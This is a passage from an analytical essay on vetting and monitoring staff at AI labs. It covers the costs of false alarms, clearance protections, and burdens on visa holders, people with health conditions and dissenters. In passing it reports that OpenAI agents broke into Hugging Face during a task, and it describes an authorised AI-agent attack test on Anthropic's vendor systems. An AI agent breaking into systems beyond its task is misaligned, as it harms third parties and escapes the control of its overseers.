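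The case offers even less evidence about vetting. The three lost their jobs over how they handled information, not over anything in their private lives. OpenAI hasn't said how it discovered the alleged violations. Huxiu, citing unnamed foreign media, reports that investigators opened the researchers' personal phones, but the researchers' letter doesn't confirm this. Staff would have more reason to fear monitoring software if it flagged the alleged violations than if a colleague reported them.

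If Wang's account is complete and an employee was fired for an accidental click despite reporting it within minutes, colleagues will learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes, as staff at Los Alamos once did. But OpenAI claims there were repeated violations, so the click may not have been the only reason for the firing.

OpenAI's culture may also have been less open than the letter suggests. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, known as "Right to Warn", that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details. We would expect this if the agreements worked, but it also makes the complaint hard to check. Both letters could be accurate if the company had become more open in between.

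OpenAI said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which include clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats still wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers.

### Does the US government require labs to vet staff?

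No US measure from 2026 appears to require AI labs to vet their employees. In a June order, the president asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In a memorandum the same month, he told national-security agencies to protect those models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In September the White House issued another order along with an industry accord, and the vice-president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

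Lab staff who work on classified government contracts need security clearances and fall under the ordinary clearance rules. For everyone else, the company decides whom to check, what to look for and what to do about the result. It can therefore adopt the intrusive parts of the clearance system without the protections that come with them.

### How a lab differs from a security agency

The table compares the position of a contractor with a clearance to that of someone in an ordinary job at a US lab.

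| | Contractor with a clearance | Employee of an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for losing access | 13 published guidelines | Company policy |
| Written reasons | Yes, before a final denial or revocation | If the company chooses to give them |
| Outside appeal | Hearing before an administrative judge | None, short of legal action |
| Questions about mental health | On every clearance form | Restricted by disability law |
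| Effect of changing employer | Same vetting in any cleared job | Depends on the new employer |

An outside check on a lab's case against an employee would matter even if labs investigate carefully. The office that reviews proposed clearance denials for contractors rejected about one in eleven of them, even though the cases came from an agency with decades of practice. A lab's new insider-risk team could easily make mistakes as often, and nobody outside the company would have the job of catching them. Labs have a fair reason to keep their alert thresholds secret, because thieves would stay below them, but that reason doesn't apply to a list of what staff may not do.

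#### Health

Lab employees have less reason than clearance holders to fear that they will lose their jobs if they get treatment. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer. After an offer, employers may ask medical questions only if they ask everyone entering the same kind of job. Once people have started work, such questions must be job-related and necessary for the business. A lab therefore probably couldn't ask all its staff the SF-86's mental-health questions every five years. It must also keep any medical information it collects confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files.

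The law limits what a lab may ask its staff more than what it may find by accident. Employees discuss their lives in work messages, put medical appointments in work calendars, and may confide in the company's own AI tools. The engineer charged in the recording case left a trail of questions to internal tools, and someone who asks one of them about panic attacks may leave a similar trail. An investigator who uses AI to read logs will come across more of this personal information than one who reads them by hand. Staff who realise this can use a private phone, but a person in crisis may not think to do so.

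#### Money

Financial checks would probably reveal less at a lab than in government. Senior researchers are highly paid, so few are likely to have the overdue debts that credit checks detect. Government clearance rules also treat unexplained wealth as a warning sign, but a share offering can make hundreds of lab employees rich at once, which would make a suspicious deposit hard to notice. The checks would find debts mostly among lower-paid people, such as guards, cleaners and junior contractors. Checking them would have some use because some can enter sensitive rooms, but most of the burden would fall on people who cannot read the code.

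#### Leaving

Many lab researchers could find work at a rival within weeks. In the model from the first section, this makes the career penalty, *L*, smaller than it is for an engineer whose profession requires a clearance. It also makes resentment more harmful to the employer. Research on workplace monitoring suggests that few staff leave because of it, but this research comes mainly from call centres and experiments. The weapons laboratories in 2000 are a closer match to AI labs, since their computer scientists also had better-paid offers elsewhere.

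A lab that drives people away also creates a security problem, because even honest employees who delete every file take what they know about its methods to their next job. If monitoring stopped one theft but sent ten researchers to competitors, the lab could end up with fewer secrets than before. As more labs adopt the same measures, employees gain less by leaving, so fewer may leave even though they still resent the monitoring.

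An accusation of leaking can also follow someone to their next employer, which makes being able to change jobs much less useful to them.

#### Outside contacts

Safety research depends on conversations that resemble leaks. An evaluator such as METR can't investigate an accident unless an employee explains the company's records. Researchers at different labs need to talk to each other to agree on common limits, which is what Balesni says he was doing. Monitoring software can record that an employee sent a document to an outsider, but not whether the employee's job required it.

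A safety researcher who doesn't know which contacts are safe could become as cautious as some US scientists with Chinese partners did, and send an evaluator only what a lawyer has approved. Legal review slows the exchange and may remove important details. Written rules would help more than reducing monitoring, because an employee who knows a contact is allowed has little to fear from a log of it.

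### How many innocent people would a lab investigate?

In an invented example, a lab has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a thief. Its monitoring detects 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent staff.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Thief (1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Innocent staff (999) | About 20 | About 979 |

The lab would investigate about 25 innocent people for every thief it caught, so a flagged person would have roughly a 1 in 26 chance of being a thief. The system is far more accurate than the polygraph in the National Research Council's example, but both would flag mostly innocent people because offenders are rare.

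A flagged person is more likely to be guilty when the lab already knows that something has happened. Suppose it finds a recording device in a room that only 20 people could have entered, and one of them planted it. With the same error rates, the monitoring would have an 80% chance of flagging the culprit and would flag about 0.4 innocent people on average, so a flagged person would be guilty about two times in three. Searching logs after an incident is therefore much fairer to staff than searching everyone's logs for signs of trouble, though it comes too late to prevent the first loss.

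False alarms add up under continuous monitoring. If 2 per cent of innocent staff were investigated each year, nearly 10 per cent would be investigated at least once in five years, assuming that errors are independent from one period to the next. At 2 per cent each quarter, it would be about a third. By then most employees would know a colleague who had been investigated.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the investigation involves. An analyst who spends ten minutes confirming that a large download was part of someone's job has not harmed that person. By contrast, Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. A lab could tolerate many false alarms if most of its checks were like the ten-minute review and left nothing permanent on the employee's record.

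### Who would bear most of the costs?

The 20 innocent people would not be a random sample of the staff. Software and investigators look for patterns, and some honest employees fit the pattern of a spy or a leaker much better than others.

#### Foreign nationals

Many AI researchers were born outside the United States. They have relatives and former colleagues abroad and travel to see them, and they may have little US credit history for a background check to search. A system that treats foreign contacts as a warning sign will flag them more often. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 employees in the example are foreign nationals with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, and the other 600 have a rate of 0.67 per cent. There are still 20 false alarms in total, but 16 of them now involve foreign nationals. The lab could still report an overall false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the same as if false alarms were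 spread evenly across staff.

Staff on work visas also have more to lose. Someone on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Being able to move easily to a rival lab protects many of their colleagues but helps them less. They may therefore be the least likely to complain about a mistaken investigation, and a lab that hears few complaints could conclude that its monitoring system is working well.

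Most foreign researchers would presumably prefer careful vetting to exclusion by nationality, if that is the political alternative. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based checks would let US labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. The argument depends on what counts as risk. In the recording case, the evidence against the engineer was his conduct around a room he had no authority to use, and a system that looked for such conduct could have found it without knowing where he was born. If the case makes labs more suspicious of every Saudi employee, they will get many more false alarms and probably catch few additional spies.

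#### People with health conditions

Software that flags unusual behaviour can flag the effects of illness. Someone with insomnia or in a manic phase may log in at four in the morning, and someone returning from sick leave may download weeks of missed work in an afternoon. New parents also keep odd hours, but they can explain why without embarrassment. When an investigator asks an employee about a late-night login, an honest answer may reveal a diagnosis, even though the question wasn't medical. The employee then has to choose between disclosing the diagnosis and giving a false explanation that the investigator may detect.

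Employees might avoid this by telling human resources about a condition in advance, but pilots and doctors often withhold this kind of information. A lab could reduce the problem by letting a clinician or counsellor outside the insider-risk team confirm that there is an innocent explanation without saying what it is.

#### Likely dissenters

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may read other teams' files to check, save copies as evidence and talk to outside experts, much as a leaker would. Insider-risk specialists also look for disgruntled employees, and someone who has publicly criticised the company is easy to mistake for one. Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. If an insider-risk team treated signing it as a warning sign, it would have hundreds more suspects but learn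 very little about who might steal a model.

When dissenters keep quiet, other people can be harmed too. A clearance holder who avoids a therapist is the person mainly harmed, but a safety researcher who decides not to mention a flaw may put customers or strangers at risk, and no survey of staff morale would count them. The three groups also overlap. A researcher who is on a visa, works with evaluators and disagrees with management has three reasons to keep quiet.

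### Weighing the costs against a stolen model

A company cannot recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them, and the thief could remove safeguards that took months to add. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a task with no thief directing them, so a hostile government that obtained similar models could presumably do worse on purpose.

The cost of false alarms alone looks small compared with a loss of this size. Suppose each mistaken investigation costs $50,000 in staff time, lost work and goodwill. Twenty of them cost $1 million, so if monitoring has a 0.8 chance of catching the thief, it pays for itself when the theft would cost more than $1.25 million. If there is only one thief in 50 years but twenty false alarms every year, the threshold rises to $62.5 million, which is still far less than a leading model is worth to the company that trained it.

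This calculation favours monitoring because it assumes that the software catches the thief before the model is stolen, and that the thief is an employee. Copying a model may take hours, while an investigation takes weeks. Outsiders also have other ways in. Huxiu describes a test that Anthropic authorised, in which a security company's AI agent attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel and customer records. In under 12 hours the agent reached meeting notes, salaries and messages about the company's most advanced model, though not its weights or code. Monitoring employees wouldn't have stopped this attack. A lab that collected records of its employees' debts and foreign contacts might also store them in systems like these, where a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people to pressure.

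The more serious omission is the harm done when staff keep quiet about faults. A model that nobody had stolen harmed Hugging Face, and outsiders understand the accident as well as they do partly because OpenAI staff explained it to METR and Redwood Research. Stolen models and hidden faults can lead to the same kind of disaster, so a measure that prevents some thefts but makes staff less candid about faults could leave the public no safer, though nobody knows how large either effect is.

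Labs may not strike this balance well by themselves, because they gain most from preventing leaks that embarrass them or help competitors, while much of the harm from an unreported danger falls on other people. They may also do too little to stop spies if security would slow them down. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. A lab could therefore strictly control conversations with journalists and evaluators while doing little to limit who can read its code.

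Limiting access avoids much of this conflict. If only 30 people can access the weights, a lab needs to watch those 30 closely and can leave the rest largely alone. Hamre's commission gave the weapons laboratories similar advice. But researchers then learn less from one another and can't spot mistakes in other teams' code if they can't read it. Safety staff would need an exception, because they can't assess a model they aren't allowed to examine.

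### Can strong security build trust?

Employees can also lose trust in a company that protects its work badly. People who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI staff had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Several former employees were not surprised when the company announced that it had found a recording device.

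These employees would have seen better security as a sign that management listened. In August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security initiative moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto its security infrastructure, one of the people said. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

Good security could also make a lab more open in some ways. A company that knows its weights are safe can give outside evaluators wider access, as Altman promised in September 2026, and has less need to treat every conversation as a possible leak. Accurate logs can clear an employee whom a colleague has wrongly accused. Staff who might face threats from a foreign government may feel safer if the company has people who can help, and limiting access to valuable material would leave fewer staff worth threatening. The restaurant study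 gives the idea some support, because honest servers worked more hours under monitoring, though they also stood to earn more tips.

Most of the OpenAI employees' complaints, however, were about controls on information. They objected that too many people could read the code and that research documents sat in widely shared systems. They weren't asking the company to examine their finances or read their messages, and a lab can't assume that staff who want tighter controls on information will accept personal monitoring. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, warned its board that the company was doing far too little to keep foreign powers from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for leaking information, a decision he regards as political, according to Huxiu. Whether or not he is right, employees who want stronger security also need to believe that the company won't use it against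 people who criticise how the company is run.
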